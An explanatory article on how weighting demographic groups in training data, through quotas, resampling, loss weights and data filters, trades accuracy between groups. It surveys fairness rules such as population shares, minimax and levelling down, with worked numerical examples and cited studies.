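# Weighting groups in training data: which populations a model serves, and what it costs in accuracy

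## What it means to weight groups in training data

Weighting groups in training data means deciding how much each group counts when a machine-learning model learns from examples. A group is any defined part of the people or data a model deals with, such as an age band, a sex or the speakers of a language. The decision matters because a single model usually has to work for several groups, and making it more accurate for one can make it less accurate for another. This problem arises in hospitals when most of the scans used to train a diagnostic model come from younger patients, and in language models when most of the training text comes from a few rich countries. Some developers set the weights on purpose, but using the data as it comes also gives every group a weight.

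### Average loss and the pull of large groups

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is a search for parameter values that give good answers on a set of examples. For each example, a program computes a loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the right answer. In an image classifier the right answer is a label, while in a language model it is the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a real text, and the loss is high when the model gave that token a low probability. Training lowers the average loss over all the examples, usually in many small steps. Each step takes a batch of examples, works out which small change to the parameters would reduce the batch's average loss, and makes that change.

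This average weights every example equally, so a group's weight is its share of the examples. If 900 of 1,000 examples come from group A and 100 from group B, the average loss is 0.9 times A's average loss plus 0.1 times B's. Suppose a change to the parameters would lower A's average loss by 0.02 and raise B's by 0.10. The overall average would still fall by 0.018 − 0.010 = 0.008, so training makes the change.

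A very crude model shows where this leads. Let the model predict days of recovery after an operation with one number for everybody, and let its loss be the squared distance from the truth. Patients in group A take 10 days and patients in group B take 20. With 90% of the examples from A, the number with the lowest average loss is 11, which is one day off for A and nine days off for B. With equal numbers of examples it is 15, five days off for each. (A model that could tell the two groups apart would predict 10 and 20 and face no conflict at all.)

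Some vocabulary makes this exact. A group's *population share* is the fraction of the people served who belong to it, and its *training share* is the fraction of the training examples that come from it. A *loss weight* is a multiplier on how much each of the group's examples counts during training; by default it is one. The *effective share* combines the last two:

effective share of a group = (its training share × its loss weight) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all groups)

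A group's effective share is how much it counts in the loss that training minimises. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) interprets this as the group's share of a population. For a given model, the weighted average loss on the training data equals, up to a constant factor and sampling error, the average loss on a population in which each group occurs in proportion to its training share times its loss weight. Any choice of data and weights therefore implies a target population, even if nobody specified it.

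People usually judge a finished model by its error, for instance the fraction of cases it gets wrong. *Group error* is the average error on the members of one group, and *aggregate error* adds the group errors up according to how common the groups are:

aggregate error = (population share of A × error on A) + (population share of B × error on B) + …

The formula holds exactly when the groups do not overlap and together cover everyone, which Rolf and colleagues assume. People belong to several groups, so a developer who cares about both age and sex has to work with combinations such as women over 65, and the number of examples in each combination shrinks quickly as more traits are combined.

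Aggregate error has the same form as the quantity that training minimises, but it weights groups by their population shares instead of their effective shares in training. A developer can make these shares match by setting each group's loss weight to its population share divided by its training share, which statisticians call importance weighting. Rolf and colleagues warn against relying on the shares alone, since they regard the number of examples from a group as an imperfect proxy for how well the data represent it.

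### Three levers on one dataset

A developer can change a group's effective share in three ways. In the dataset with 900 examples from A and 100 from B, the aim might be to raise B's effective share to one half.

The developer can collect by quota, reserving a fixed number or fraction of the training examples for a group and gathering data until the quota is full. Here that means finding 800 more examples from B. A developer starting from nothing and able to collect 1,000 examples would reserve 500 places for each group. Rolf and colleagues give an example from face recognition. After a 2018 audit found poor accuracy for certain groups, companies collected extra data from those groups, and overall accuracy often rose as well.

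Resampling needs no new data. The training program either draws each of B's 100 examples nine times for every pass over A's 900, or discards 800 of A's examples so that each group has 100. Loss weighting leaves the dataset unchanged and multiplies the loss on each example from B by nine. B's share of the data times its weight is then 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, and A's is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so each group makes up half of the total.

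| Lever | Examples in training | Training share of B | Loss weight of B (A = 1) | Effective share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 A, 100 B | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Quota | 900 A, 900 B, all different | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| Resampling, repeating B | 900 A, 100 B drawn nine times each | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| Resampling, discarding A | 100 A, 100 B | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| Loss weights | 900 A, 100 B | 10% | 9 | 50% |

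The last column does not capture everything, since 900 different examples from B carry more information than 100 examples counted nine times.

Developers of language models mostly use resampling. OLMo-core's *Data Mixing*, the guide to an open-source library for training language models, describes a configuration in which the developer lists the sources of text and gives each a target ratio, with the ratios summing to one. A second setting limits repetition, where a factor of 1.0 forbids it and 2.0 lets each item appear twice, so repeating B as in the table would take a factor of 9. A third setting caps the fraction of a source that training may use. If a source is too small for its ratio and the developer has not allowed repetition, the program stops with an error. The ratios apply to files, so someone who wants to set the share of a dialect or an age band must first sort the text by that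 group, and web text rarely comes with the information needed to do that.

### Which of two models is more accurate

Suppose a developer trains two models and gives group B a higher effective share in the second. Model 1 errs on 5% of group A and 15% of group B. Model 2 errs on 6% of group A and 9% of group B.

| | Error on A | Error on B | Aggregate error, shares 90/10 | Aggregate error, shares 50/50 |
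|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5% | 15% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Model 2 | 6% | 9% | 6.3% | 7.5% |

If nine in ten of the people served belong to group A, model 1 is more accurate. Per 1,000 people, it makes 45 errors on A and 15 on B, or 60 in all, while model 2 makes 54 and 9, or 63 in all. If the groups are equal in size, model 2 is much more accurate. Model 2 becomes the more accurate one once B's share of the population exceeds one seventh, about 14%. Two hospitals with different patients could therefore correctly choose different models from the same pair.

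So "more accurate" has no meaning until someone names a *target population*, the mix of groups the model should be accurate for. The mix can be measured from who uses the model or set by policy (how to choose it is a separate and more contested question). Very often nobody names it, and a developer reports one accuracy figure on a test set, whose mix of groups becomes the target population by default. With a test set of 90% A, a team comparing the two models would keep model 1 and might never learn that it makes errors on B three times as often as on A. Rolf and colleagues make the same point about test data with little diversity, where a good aggregate figure can hide large differences in performance between groups.

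### Leaving the data alone

If a developer sets no weights, every group has a weight of one, and its effective share equals its training share. This is the simplest option in OLMo-core, where the developer passes a list of files that are all "treated uniformly without additional weighting". Treating files uniformly doesn't treat people equally, because the training shares already reflect who writes on the web and what the developers discarded.

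Access to the web is unequal. According to the International Telecommunication Union's *Connecting the world and beyond* (2025), 94% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 23% in low-income countries. The figures are 85% in urban areas and 58% in rural areas, and 77% for men and 71% for women. People need to be online to write web pages, but not everyone online writes them, so these gaps do not measure the gaps in text. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026). Common Crawl, whose web archive feeds most open training collections, started a project in 2024 to counter the over-representation of English in its data.

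In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to count text by region as well. They labelled the 30.9 billion documents of FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections built from Common Crawl, and found that coverage differs between world regions by a factor of more than a hundred. When they divided the text more finely by language and country, the largest group was British English, with 1.33 billion documents, and the smallest was Chichewa in Malawi, with 546. The labels are rough because they come from web addresses, which are weak evidence of where an author lives, and only about a quarter of the documents received one. These weaknesses could shift the figures a good deal, but they are unlikely to explain differences this large.

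Developers then filter the crawled pages. They drop pages that contain words on a block list, pages that a classifier scores as toxic or low quality, and pages that a language identifier does not recognise as the language they want. Each filter acts as a weight on groups, even though its rules don't refer to them. Suppose a filter keeps 90% of A's documents and 60% of B's. In the 900/100 dataset, this leaves 810 documents from A and 60 from B, so B's training share falls from 10% to 6.9%. A loss weight of two thirds (0.60 ÷ 0.90) on B in the unfiltered dataset would have produced the same effective share.

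This hidden weight can be calculated for one well-known filter, the block list used to build C4. Google made C4 from Common Crawl in 2019 and left out every page containing a word from the list, which was mostly sexual terms. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) compared C4 with a version made without the list, using a classifier to find documents in African American English, which the paper calls African American Language. The list cut the whole collection from 395 million documents to 365 million, a reduction of about 8%, and the African American English documents from 447,032 to 280,604, a reduction of 37%. Dividing the fraction of African American English documents kept by the fraction of all documents kept gives a weight of about 0.68. The list therefore had the same effect on African American English as multiplying its training loss by 0.68 and leaving everything else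 at one. An earlier audit of the same list, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), found removal rates of 42% for African American English and 32% for Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% for White-aligned English.

The weight of 0.68 is a rough estimate. The classifier learned from Twitter posts and makes many mistakes on web pages. Native speakers who checked a sample from C4 found recognisable features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts it had picked out, and many of the rest were lists of search terms or the names of rappers. The estimate also counts documents, whereas training averages over tokens, and in another web collection that Deas and colleagues sampled, the African American English texts were on average about a third shorter than the White-aligned ones. Filtering also changes the makeup of the remaining texts, which a true loss weight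 would not do. Sentences without a form of "to be" ("he running"), among the most common features of the dialect, were far rarer after filtering. The list partly did what its makers wanted, since the native speakers judged fewer of the remaining texts inappropriate for a language model to produce, though they still judged 28.9% inappropriate.

Most newer filters also favor White-aligned text. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of African American and White-aligned texts, and 13 of them gave the African American texts lower average scores. These scores don't show how much text a filter would remove, because that depends on the cut-off a developer picks. They also don't show how much harm losing that text does. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found that recent models from four families, including GPT-5.5, still reason less accurately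 when a problem is written in African American English than when it is written in standard American English. Elle traces the gap to several stages of building a model, but did not test whether a larger share of African American English in the training data would close it.

Filters can affect people differently by occupation and region as well as by dialect. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) ran ten common filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. Discarding the lowest-scoring tenth of pages under a quality classifier modelled on GPT-3's removed a third of the home inspectors' pages. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations generally scored lower. One language identifier was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English-language site from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, partly because many Asian sites mix languages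 or list product names. The evidence on wealth is less consistent. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and on pages popular with Reddit users favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas, but Lucy and colleagues found no significant relation between a country's filter scores and its economic output.

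Different filters can push the same group in opposite directions. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) measured how often filters remove mentions of well-known people. The block list behind C4 removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men, a weight of 0.98 on the women relative to the men. A quality classifier removed 33.1% and 44.6%, a weight of about 1.2. A developer who applied both filters would have raised the women's share. A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The block list accounted for 76.8% of the flagged sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two human annotators who read a sample of the flagged sentences would have kept 88.5% of them. Both studies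 measured whom a text mentions, not who wrote it.

All of these calculations rely on open collections or on filters that researchers could rebuild. Stranisci and Hardmeier also read 55 technical reports on language models and found that disclosure had declined. The reports on ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, do not mention filtering harmful text, and Google's report on Gemini says only that the team filters according to its own policies. Readers of these reports cannot work out what fraction of any group's writing survived filtering, or how much weight the group has as a result.

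## Rules for deciding whose performance counts

A developer who sets weights on purpose needs a rule for choosing them. Most proposals amount to one of five rules, each with its own quantity to minimise:

- Match the population served: minimise the aggregate error, with each group's share of the people served as its weight.
- Match the paying users: minimise the same sum, with each group's share of the paying users as its weight.
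- Give groups equal shares: minimise the plain average of the group errors, so that each of K groups has a weight of 1/K.
- Minimise worst-group error: minimise the largest of the group errors, whichever group it belongs to.
- Equalise group errors: minimise the gap between the largest and the smallest group error, if possible to zero.

Suppose the developer of models 1 and 2 trains two more. Model 3 errs on 8% of each group, and model 4 on 9% of each.

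| | Error on A | Error on B | Aggregate error, shares 90/10 | Aggregate error, shares 50/50 | Worst-group error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5% | 15% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 15% | 10 points |
| Model 2 | 6% | 9% | 6.3% | 7.5% | 9% | 3 points |
| Model 3 | 8% | 8% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8% | 0 |
| Model 4 | 9% | 9% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 9% | 0 |

As before, matching a 90/10 population selects model 1, equal shares select model 2, and minimising worst-group error selects model 3. Equalising errors does not decide between models 3 and 4, because both have a gap of zero, although model 3 is better for everybody. When the developer matches the paying users, the choice depends on B's share of them, which varies between businesses. If B makes up 5%, model 1 has the lowest weighted error (5.5%, against 6.15% for model 2). If B makes up 20%, model 2 has the lowest (6.6%, against 7.0% for model 1).

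Population shares and equal shares are the two ends of a scale. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, cover the whole scale with one formula, in which the groups are languages:

weight of a language = (its number of speakers)^τ ÷ (the sum of the same power over all languages)

An exponent τ of 1 weights languages by their number of speakers, and a τ of 0 weights them all equally. At τ = 0.5, a group with a tenth of the people gets a quarter of the weight, which is enough to select model 2. The exponent also changes which languages most need work. When Blasi and colleagues weighted languages by number of speakers, the priorities were populous languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. An intermediate exponent prioritized large but badly served languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba,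 and an exponent near zero prioritized languages of small communities, such as Warlpiri and North Sami.

All five rules concern the finished model's errors. They do not determine how much data to take from each group, because some groups are easier to learn than others. *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets* (2022) treats this as dividing a fixed budget, using estimates of how fast each group's performance improves with more data and what each sample costs. In a simulation of polygenic risk scores, which predict disease from many genetic variants, adjusting the division as the data came in gave better results than equal or proportional sampling.

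### What "representative" can mean

Developers often defend a dataset by calling it representative, a word that can support several of these rules. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the word's history and find no single meaning. In one sense, a representative sample is a miniature of the population, with the same proportions. The statistician Anders Kiaer argued for such samples in the 1890s, when many of his colleagues insisted on counting everyone. The rules of matching the population and matching the paying users both use this sense and differ only in which population they copy.

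Other writers call a dataset representative when it has equal numbers from each subgroup, which is the sense behind equal shares. Still others mean coverage, which is having enough examples from every group to predict accurately for its members. Coverage fits the worst-group rule best, since a group that is hard to predict may need more than an equal share of the examples. "Representative" can also mean typical, as when one town stands for a whole country. A developer who builds for "the typical user" relies on this sense, though none of the five rules does.

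The dataset with 900 examples from A and 100 from B is representative if the word means having the same proportions as a 90/10 population, but not if it means having equal numbers from each group. A developer could truthfully call it representative and still release model 1, which gets 15% of B wrong. Chasalow and Levy find the same ambiguity in the phrase "representation bias". Some researchers use it when a sample's proportions don't match the population's, and others when a model performs worse on a small group even though the group's proportion is right.

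In the 1930s the statistician Jerzy Neyman showed how to draw valid conclusions from a disproportionate sample by weighting the results, provided each person's chance of selection is known. A developer can therefore test a model on equal numbers of people from groups A and B, which gives a much better estimate of the error on B, and still compute the aggregate error for a population that is 90% A and 10% B.

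Even a sample that matches its population exactly depends on someone's choice of population. Early Gallup polls undersampled African Americans, immigrants, women and people on low incomes. Chasalow and Levy report a historian's explanation that these people did not fit the pollsters' idea of a likely voter. A company that matches its data to its paying users makes a similar choice, and can describe the result as representative of its users.

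### Training for the worst-off group

A developer can look up population shares in advance, but not which weights will minimise the largest error, and equal weights often fail to do so. Suppose training could choose only among the four models, and B had an effective share of w. The weighted error would be 6% + 3w points for model 2 and 8% for model 3, so training would choose model 3 only if w exceeded two thirds. In a simulated example in *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020), where one group's data are noisier than the other's, neither ordinary training nor training on equal shares reached the smallest worst-group error.

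Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, finds the weights during training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a version that works for large neural networks. It repeats four steps:

1. Estimate each group's loss under the current model.
2. Multiply each group's weight by the exponential of its loss times a step size.
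3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Change the model's parameters slightly to reduce the weighted loss.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 each, their losses are 0.2 and 0.8, and the step size is 1. Multiplying the weights by e^0.2 ≈ 1.22 and e^0.8 ≈ 2.23 gives 0.61 and 1.11, and dividing by their sum, 1.72, gives about 0.35 and 0.65. The next parameter update therefore counts the second group almost twice as much as the first. If the losses stayed the same, another round would raise the second group's weight to 0.77. Because the multiplications accumulate, a group with a higher loss keeps gaining weight until its loss falls to the level of the others'. Sagawa and colleagues report that the extra steps change the running time by less than 5%.

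*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) describes the same process as a game between a learner, who picks the model with the lowest weighted error, and a regulator, who shifts weight towards the groups with high errors. In this version, the learner fully trains a model in every round, and the final predictor picks at random among all these models. The paper proves that, for K groups, ln K ÷ (2ε²) rounds bring the worst-group error within ε of the smallest possible. For two groups and a margin of one percentage point, that is about 3,500 rounds. The proof assumes that the learner finds the best model each time, which is realistic for linear regression but generally not for classifiers.

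*Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (2020) uses a simpler method that takes each new training example from whichever group is currently worst off. The method provably reaches the right answer for convex problems, in which the loss has a single valley. The evidence for neural networks is less encouraging, since Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier method of picking the worst group at each step was sometimes unstable. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (2021) applies the idea to data collection, where the developer allocates more of a sampling budget to the groups that turn out to be harder.

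Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ordinary training and with drawing equally from every group. One task was to judge whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models tend to treat words like "never" as a sign of contradiction, so the researchers formed six groups based on the right answer and whether such words were present. The smallest group had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. Accuracy on the worst group was 66.4% with ordinary training, 64.8% with equal draws and 77.7% with group DRO. Equal draws seem to have given the rare group too much weight, which lowered accuracy on the others. They worked much better on a bird-recognition task, where worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with equal draws and 91.4% with group DRO. For the group DRO results, the researchers kept the models from fitting their training data perfectly.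 Without that precaution, the method often brought little gain.

Whether a fixed set of weights can also minimise the worst-off group's loss depends on the kind of model. A model is on the frontier if no other model lowers one group's error without raising another's. Martinez and colleagues prove that, under convexity, every model on the frontier minimises the weighted loss for some choice of weights, and they argue that large neural networks are flexible enough to come close to this condition. In a non-convex counterexample from Sagawa and colleagues, a compromise between two groups keeps the larger loss at 0.6, but every choice of weights leads to a model that suits one group and leaves the other with a loss of 1.0.

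### Ties and caps

Researchers call the worst-group rule minimax fairness because it minimises the maximum group error. It often leaves ties. Without model 3, models 2 and 4 would tie for the smallest worst-group error, at 9%, although model 2's error for group A is three percentage points lower. In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana and colleagues break ties by choosing the model with the lowest overall error, which here would be model 2.

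Lexicographic fairness breaks ties by applying the same rule to the next-worst group. As *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) defines it, the developer keeps only the models with the smallest worst-group error, then among those keeps the ones with the smallest second-highest group error, and so on. This also selects model 2 over model 4, but the two ways of breaking ties can give different results. Suppose one model has errors of 10%, 9% and 2% on three groups, and another has 10%, 6% and 6%. The lexicographic rule selects the second model, but the first has a lower overall error if most people belong to the third group.

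Lexicographic fairness is also very sensitive to small mistakes. In a numerical version of an example from Diana and colleagues, a developer can use either of two models or a random mixture of them. The first model has error rates of 50%, 50% and 0% on three groups, and the second has 50.2%, 0% and 50%. The exact rule selects the first model. If the developer overestimates the smallest achievable worst-group error by 0.1 points and allows 50.1%, a half-and-half mixture becomes acceptable, which raises the third group's error from zero to 25%. Estimation errors of 0.1 points are unavoidable with real data, so the researchers had to define a more stable, approximate version of the rule.

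A developer can also cap every group's error and minimise aggregate error within that limit. *Minimax Group Fairness* includes an algorithm for this. A 10% cap rules out model 1, and at 90/10 shares model 2 has the lowest aggregate error of the rest. An 8% cap leaves only model 3. The cap makes explicit how much error on one group the developer will accept to reduce error on the others, and small changes in it can change aggregate error substantially.

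### Counting people, groups or the worst off

The argument for weighting groups by population share is that an error does the same harm whoever suffers it, and harms to different people add up. On this view, the best model is the one that makes the fewest errors on the people it serves, and minimising that total requires those weights. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022), a study of Indian languages, weights languages by number of speakers because its aim is "people-centric". The argument is strong in the running example, where for every 1,000 people served, replacing model 1 with model 2 spares six people in B an error but causes errors for nine more in A.

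An opponent can object to adding up harms, because a total ignores who bears the errors. Under model 1, each member of B runs three times the risk of a member of A, and the rule would allow almost any risk for B if the group were small enough. Population shares can also reflect past failures. If a service works badly for B, people in B stop using it, their share of users falls, and the rule then gives them even less weight. Chasalow and Levy describe a related dispute from the 1880s, when American life insurers charged Black customers the same premiums as white customers for two thirds of the benefit and justified this with mortality statistics. Campaigners replied that figures shaped by slavery could not predict the future, and that Black customers had a right to equal treatment even if the figures were accurate.

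Weighting groups by their share of paying users assumes that people who fund a model have a stronger claim on it. One argument for this is that payment reflects how much people value a service, but it also depends on how much money they have. Blasi and colleagues found that the approximate economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of research papers on it better than the number of speakers did. Economic output and number of speakers are closely correlated, and the study counted papers rather than products, so it is only weak evidence about what companies do.

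Equal shares make most sense if groups have claims of their own. Being able to use one's language in public life is a benefit that a community shares, and its claim to that benefit doesn't grow with its size, so each community should count once. A more modest argument is that a developer who doesn't know where a model will be used has no reason to favour one group. The objection is that equal shares give each person in a smaller group more weight. If 100 people in B count as much as 900 in A, each person in B counts nine times as much as each person in A. Equal shares for languages would also give Latin the same weight as Igbo, which has about 31 million speakers.

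The worst-group rule rests on a different idea of fairness, that people who share a system should be able to justify its inequalities to those it serves worst. Those people have good reason to object if another model would leave the worst-served group better off, so the developer should choose the model with the smallest worst-group error. This resembles John Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. The rule is also useful when a developer cannot predict who will use the model. Aggregate error is a weighted average of the group errors, so it cannot exceed the worst-group error on any mix of the listed groups.

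However, this rule can allow many more errors in A for each one it prevents in B. For every 1,000 people served, replacing model 2 with model 3 prevents one error in B and causes 18 more in A. The rule would require this change as long as A's error stayed below 9%, which allows up to 26 more errors in A. The smaller B's share of the people served, the more errors in A the rule allows for each one it prevents in B.

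Raw errors may also be a poor measure of who is worst off, because some groups are harder to predict than others. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, propose measuring the fraction of the achievable improvement that each group receives:

relative improvement = (baseline loss − model's loss) ÷ (baseline loss − lowest achievable loss for the group)

Under the rule of Han and colleagues, the developer calculates what fraction of the possible improvement over a baseline each group receives, then maximises the smallest fraction. The baseline is a crude default, such as predicting the average for everyone. Suppose, using errors as losses, that the baseline error is 20% for both groups and the lowest achievable errors are 4% for A and 7% for B. Model 2 gives A 88% of its possible improvement and B 85%, while model 3 gives A 75% and B 92%. The rule would select model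 2, and treat A as the neglected group under model 3. The result depends on the choice of baseline and on estimates of the lowest achievable errors, which may be rough for a group with little data.

Predicting income from age for white and non-white workers in North Dakota illustrates the problem. Minimising the largest regret, the gap between a group's loss and its lowest achievable loss, gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement but left white workers worse off than if the model had ignored age. Maximising the smallest relative improvement gave both groups 57% of their possible improvement.

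A developer who looks only at group errors could also miss people whom the model serves very badly in a group that does well on average. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) point out in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* that most theories of distributive justice concern individuals, although Rawls wrote about representative members of social classes. To apply Rawls's idea to individuals, they suggest looking at the worst-off 5% of people and then checking whether some groups are overrepresented among them.

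### Levelling down

Moving from model 2 to model 4 closes the gap by raising A's error from 6% to 9%, while B's stays at 9%. This is levelling down, in which one group does worse and no group does better. Moving from model 2 to model 3 also raises A's error, but it lowers B's by one percentage point, so it is a trade between the groups.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that common fairness methods level down by default, meaning they close gaps between groups by making results worse for the better-served group. Suppose a system that predicts lung cancer misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developer can lower the threshold for flagging Black patients, which catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. At some point the false alarms do too much harm to lower the threshold further. The only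 way left to close the gap is to miss more cancers among white patients, which helps nobody.

Software produces this result because developers usually set it to find the most accurate model that satisfies an equality condition. Changing a model's least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such predictions. Lowering one group a little and raising the other a little therefore loses less accuracy than raising the worse-off group all the way. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two fairness toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and the better-off group did worse than before in both. On census data, they then raised the rate of favourable decisions for women to the men's level without lowering the men's rate. This reduced accuracy more than the usual method did. The curves comparing the two methods are based on the same data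 used to fit the models.

The moral argument is that equality is normally valuable for what it does for people. Someone who values equality for its own sake can accept model 4, but few philosophers think only equality matters. Mittelstadt and colleagues allow some exceptions. Taking away an entrenched advantage can be fair when people compete for scarce places, and levelling down can serve as a protest, as when Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had settled whether same-sex couples could marry. These reasons rarely apply to a diagnostic model, because one patient getting an accurate diagnosis does not prevent another from getting one.

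Instead of equality, they recommend minimum rates, such as a fraction of cancers that the system must catch in every group. Like a cap on group error, a minimum rate means a developer gains nothing by making the system worse for any group. Hertweck and colleagues give an example of why a minimum can matter more than equality. Ten people each need five units of food to survive, but there are only forty units. Dividing the food equally would give each person four units and kill all ten, while giving five units each to eight people could save those eight.

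Someone who cares about equal errors can still avoid needless harm by starting from a minimax model, which is never worse for any group than an equal-error model from the same set. If an equal-error model gives every group an error of e, its worst-group error is also e. The minimax model has the smallest possible worst-group error, so none of its group errors can exceed e. In the running example without model 3, model 2 is minimax and model 4 has equal errors, and model 2 is better for A and no worse for B.

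Martinez and colleagues add that a policymaker who insists on equal errors can take the minimax model and raise its error for the better-off groups until all groups' errors match. No other equal-error model does better for any group. The procedure also shows exactly how much error equality adds, which here is three points for A. They leave the decision about whether to equalize errors to the policymaker. Their result compares only errors, for a fixed list of groups, and they assume that the labels are free of discrimination. If past discrimination has corrupted the labels, a low measured error on B may mean that the model has learned to repeat that discrimination.

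### Who draws the groups

All of these rules require someone to decide first which groups to list. Matching the population depends least on that decision, because splitting A into smaller groups leaves a given model's aggregate error unchanged. Equal shares are easy to manipulate. Splitting A into nine groups, each as large as B, reduces B's weight from a half to a tenth and moves the choice from model 2 back to model 1. Splitting a group can never lower a given model's worst-group error, because at least one part must have an error as high as the whole group's. If B's 9% error under model 2 is the average of two equal halves with errors of 5% and 13%, listing them separately raises the worst-group error to 13%.

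The worst-group rule protects only the groups that someone lists. Chasalow and Levy recount that *Middletown*, a 1929 study of a town it presented as representative of American life, left Black residents out of its results because the researchers wanted a homogeneous population to study. No sample can match a population on every trait at once, so its designers must choose which traits matter, and their ideals can influence the choice.

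Overlapping groups are another problem for equal shares. If "women" and "people over 65" are both on the list, a woman of 70 counts towards both and so counts more than a man of 70. The worst-group rule handles overlap better, because a list of groups has a largest error whether or not the groups overlap, and Diana and colleagues designed their algorithms for this case. But they show that how reliably the worst-group error can be estimated depends mainly on the size of the smallest group. If the true error is 10%, an estimate from 50 people is typically off by about four percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for 5,000 people. On a long list of small groups, the one that looks worst may do so only by chance.

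### Groups that refuse, and groups that others neglect

Some groups do not want anyone to collect their data. The rules mostly treat a larger weight as a benefit, but more data can also mean more surveillance, and Chasalow and Levy mention a 2019 workshop titled "Please Don't Include Us". Refusal is a particular problem for the worst-group rule, because a group that refuses will often have a high error, which is a reason to seek more of its data. If the group refuses completely, the developer cannot measure its error and the group drops out of the comparison.

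A company or the police can still use a model on a group that refuses to supply data. A poor face-recognition system may be more likely to match an innocent person to a suspect, so staying out of the data can increase the harm. A developer who respects the refusal can give more weight to the examples that members have willingly provided, or decline to deploy the model where it would affect the group. If the group objects to the system itself, changing the weights is no substitute for declining to deploy it. Chasalow and Levy say that whether inclusion is worse than exclusion depends on the context, and they do not try to settle the question.

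The same loss weights that help a group can also be used to harm it. In the 900/100 dataset, halving B's loss weight cuts its effective share from 10% to 5.3%, and a weight of zero removes it from training. A state could do this to a minority's language, or a company to customers it does not want. Of the five rules, only matching the paying users would justify giving a small, badly served group less weight than its population share, and it would allow a weight of zero for a group that pays nothing.

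A shortage of models for a language does not establish that anyone held it back on purpose. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counted the models available for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers explained only about 30% of the variation in the number of models. Breton, with some 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo. The researchers link the pattern partly to state policy, since governments fund languages according to existing policies on official status and education. Nearly all of the 116 best-supported languages are official languages of states or international bodies. The counts show where effort went but not why, and they don't measure whether the models work well.

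A low weight alone doesn't prove neglect either, because a group that is easy to predict may do well with few examples. A better test is how much serving the group better would raise other groups' error. Switching from model 1 to model 2 would lower B's error by six points and raise A's by one. If B is a tenth of the people served, a developer who knows this can still defend keeping model 1 because it makes fewer errors in total. That defence would fail if B were a third, because model 2 would then make fewer.

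## Collecting more data from a group and reweighting the data at hand

The method used to serve one group better partly determines how much accuracy other groups lose. Collecting new examples from a group and giving more weight to its existing ones both raise its effective share of the training data, but only new examples add information about the group.

Doctors widely used results from the Framingham Heart Study, which began in 1948, to predict heart disease, but nearly all of its original participants were white. In *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024) recount that the predictions were inaccurate for non-white patients. When researchers estimated the coefficients for the same risk factors from racially diverse cohorts, the formulas predicted about equally well across racial groups. Reweighting the original data could not have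 achieved this, because the study had almost no non-white participants.

### What a weight cannot add

Reweighting has a similar limit when a group has some examples but not many. Suppose recovery times in group B average 20 days with a standard deviation of 5 days, and a developer estimates the average from 100 patients. The estimate would typically be off by 5 ÷ √100 = 0.5 days. Counting each patient nine times gives the same estimate, because the copies repeat whatever was unusual about those 100 people. An estimate from 900 different patients would typically be off by only 0.17 days.

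Weights do change an average taken over both groups. They bring it closer to the average in the target population, but they also make it noisier, because it now depends heavily on a few examples. The statistician Leslie Kish proposed a measure of this loss in 1965. It converts a weighted sample into an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give as precise an estimate. The blog Healthcare Economist writes it as:

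effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

In the dataset with 900 examples from A and 100 from B, a loss weight of nine on B gives the groups equal effective shares. The weights add up to 900 × 1 + 100 × 9 = 1,800, and their squares add up to 900 × 1 + 100 × 81 = 9,000. The effective sample size is 1,800² ÷ 9,000 = 360, so weighting reduces the sample's precision by almost two thirds. Discarding 800 of A's examples instead would reduce it further, leaving 200 equally weighted examples. Collecting 800 more examples from B would give 1,800 equally weighted examples.

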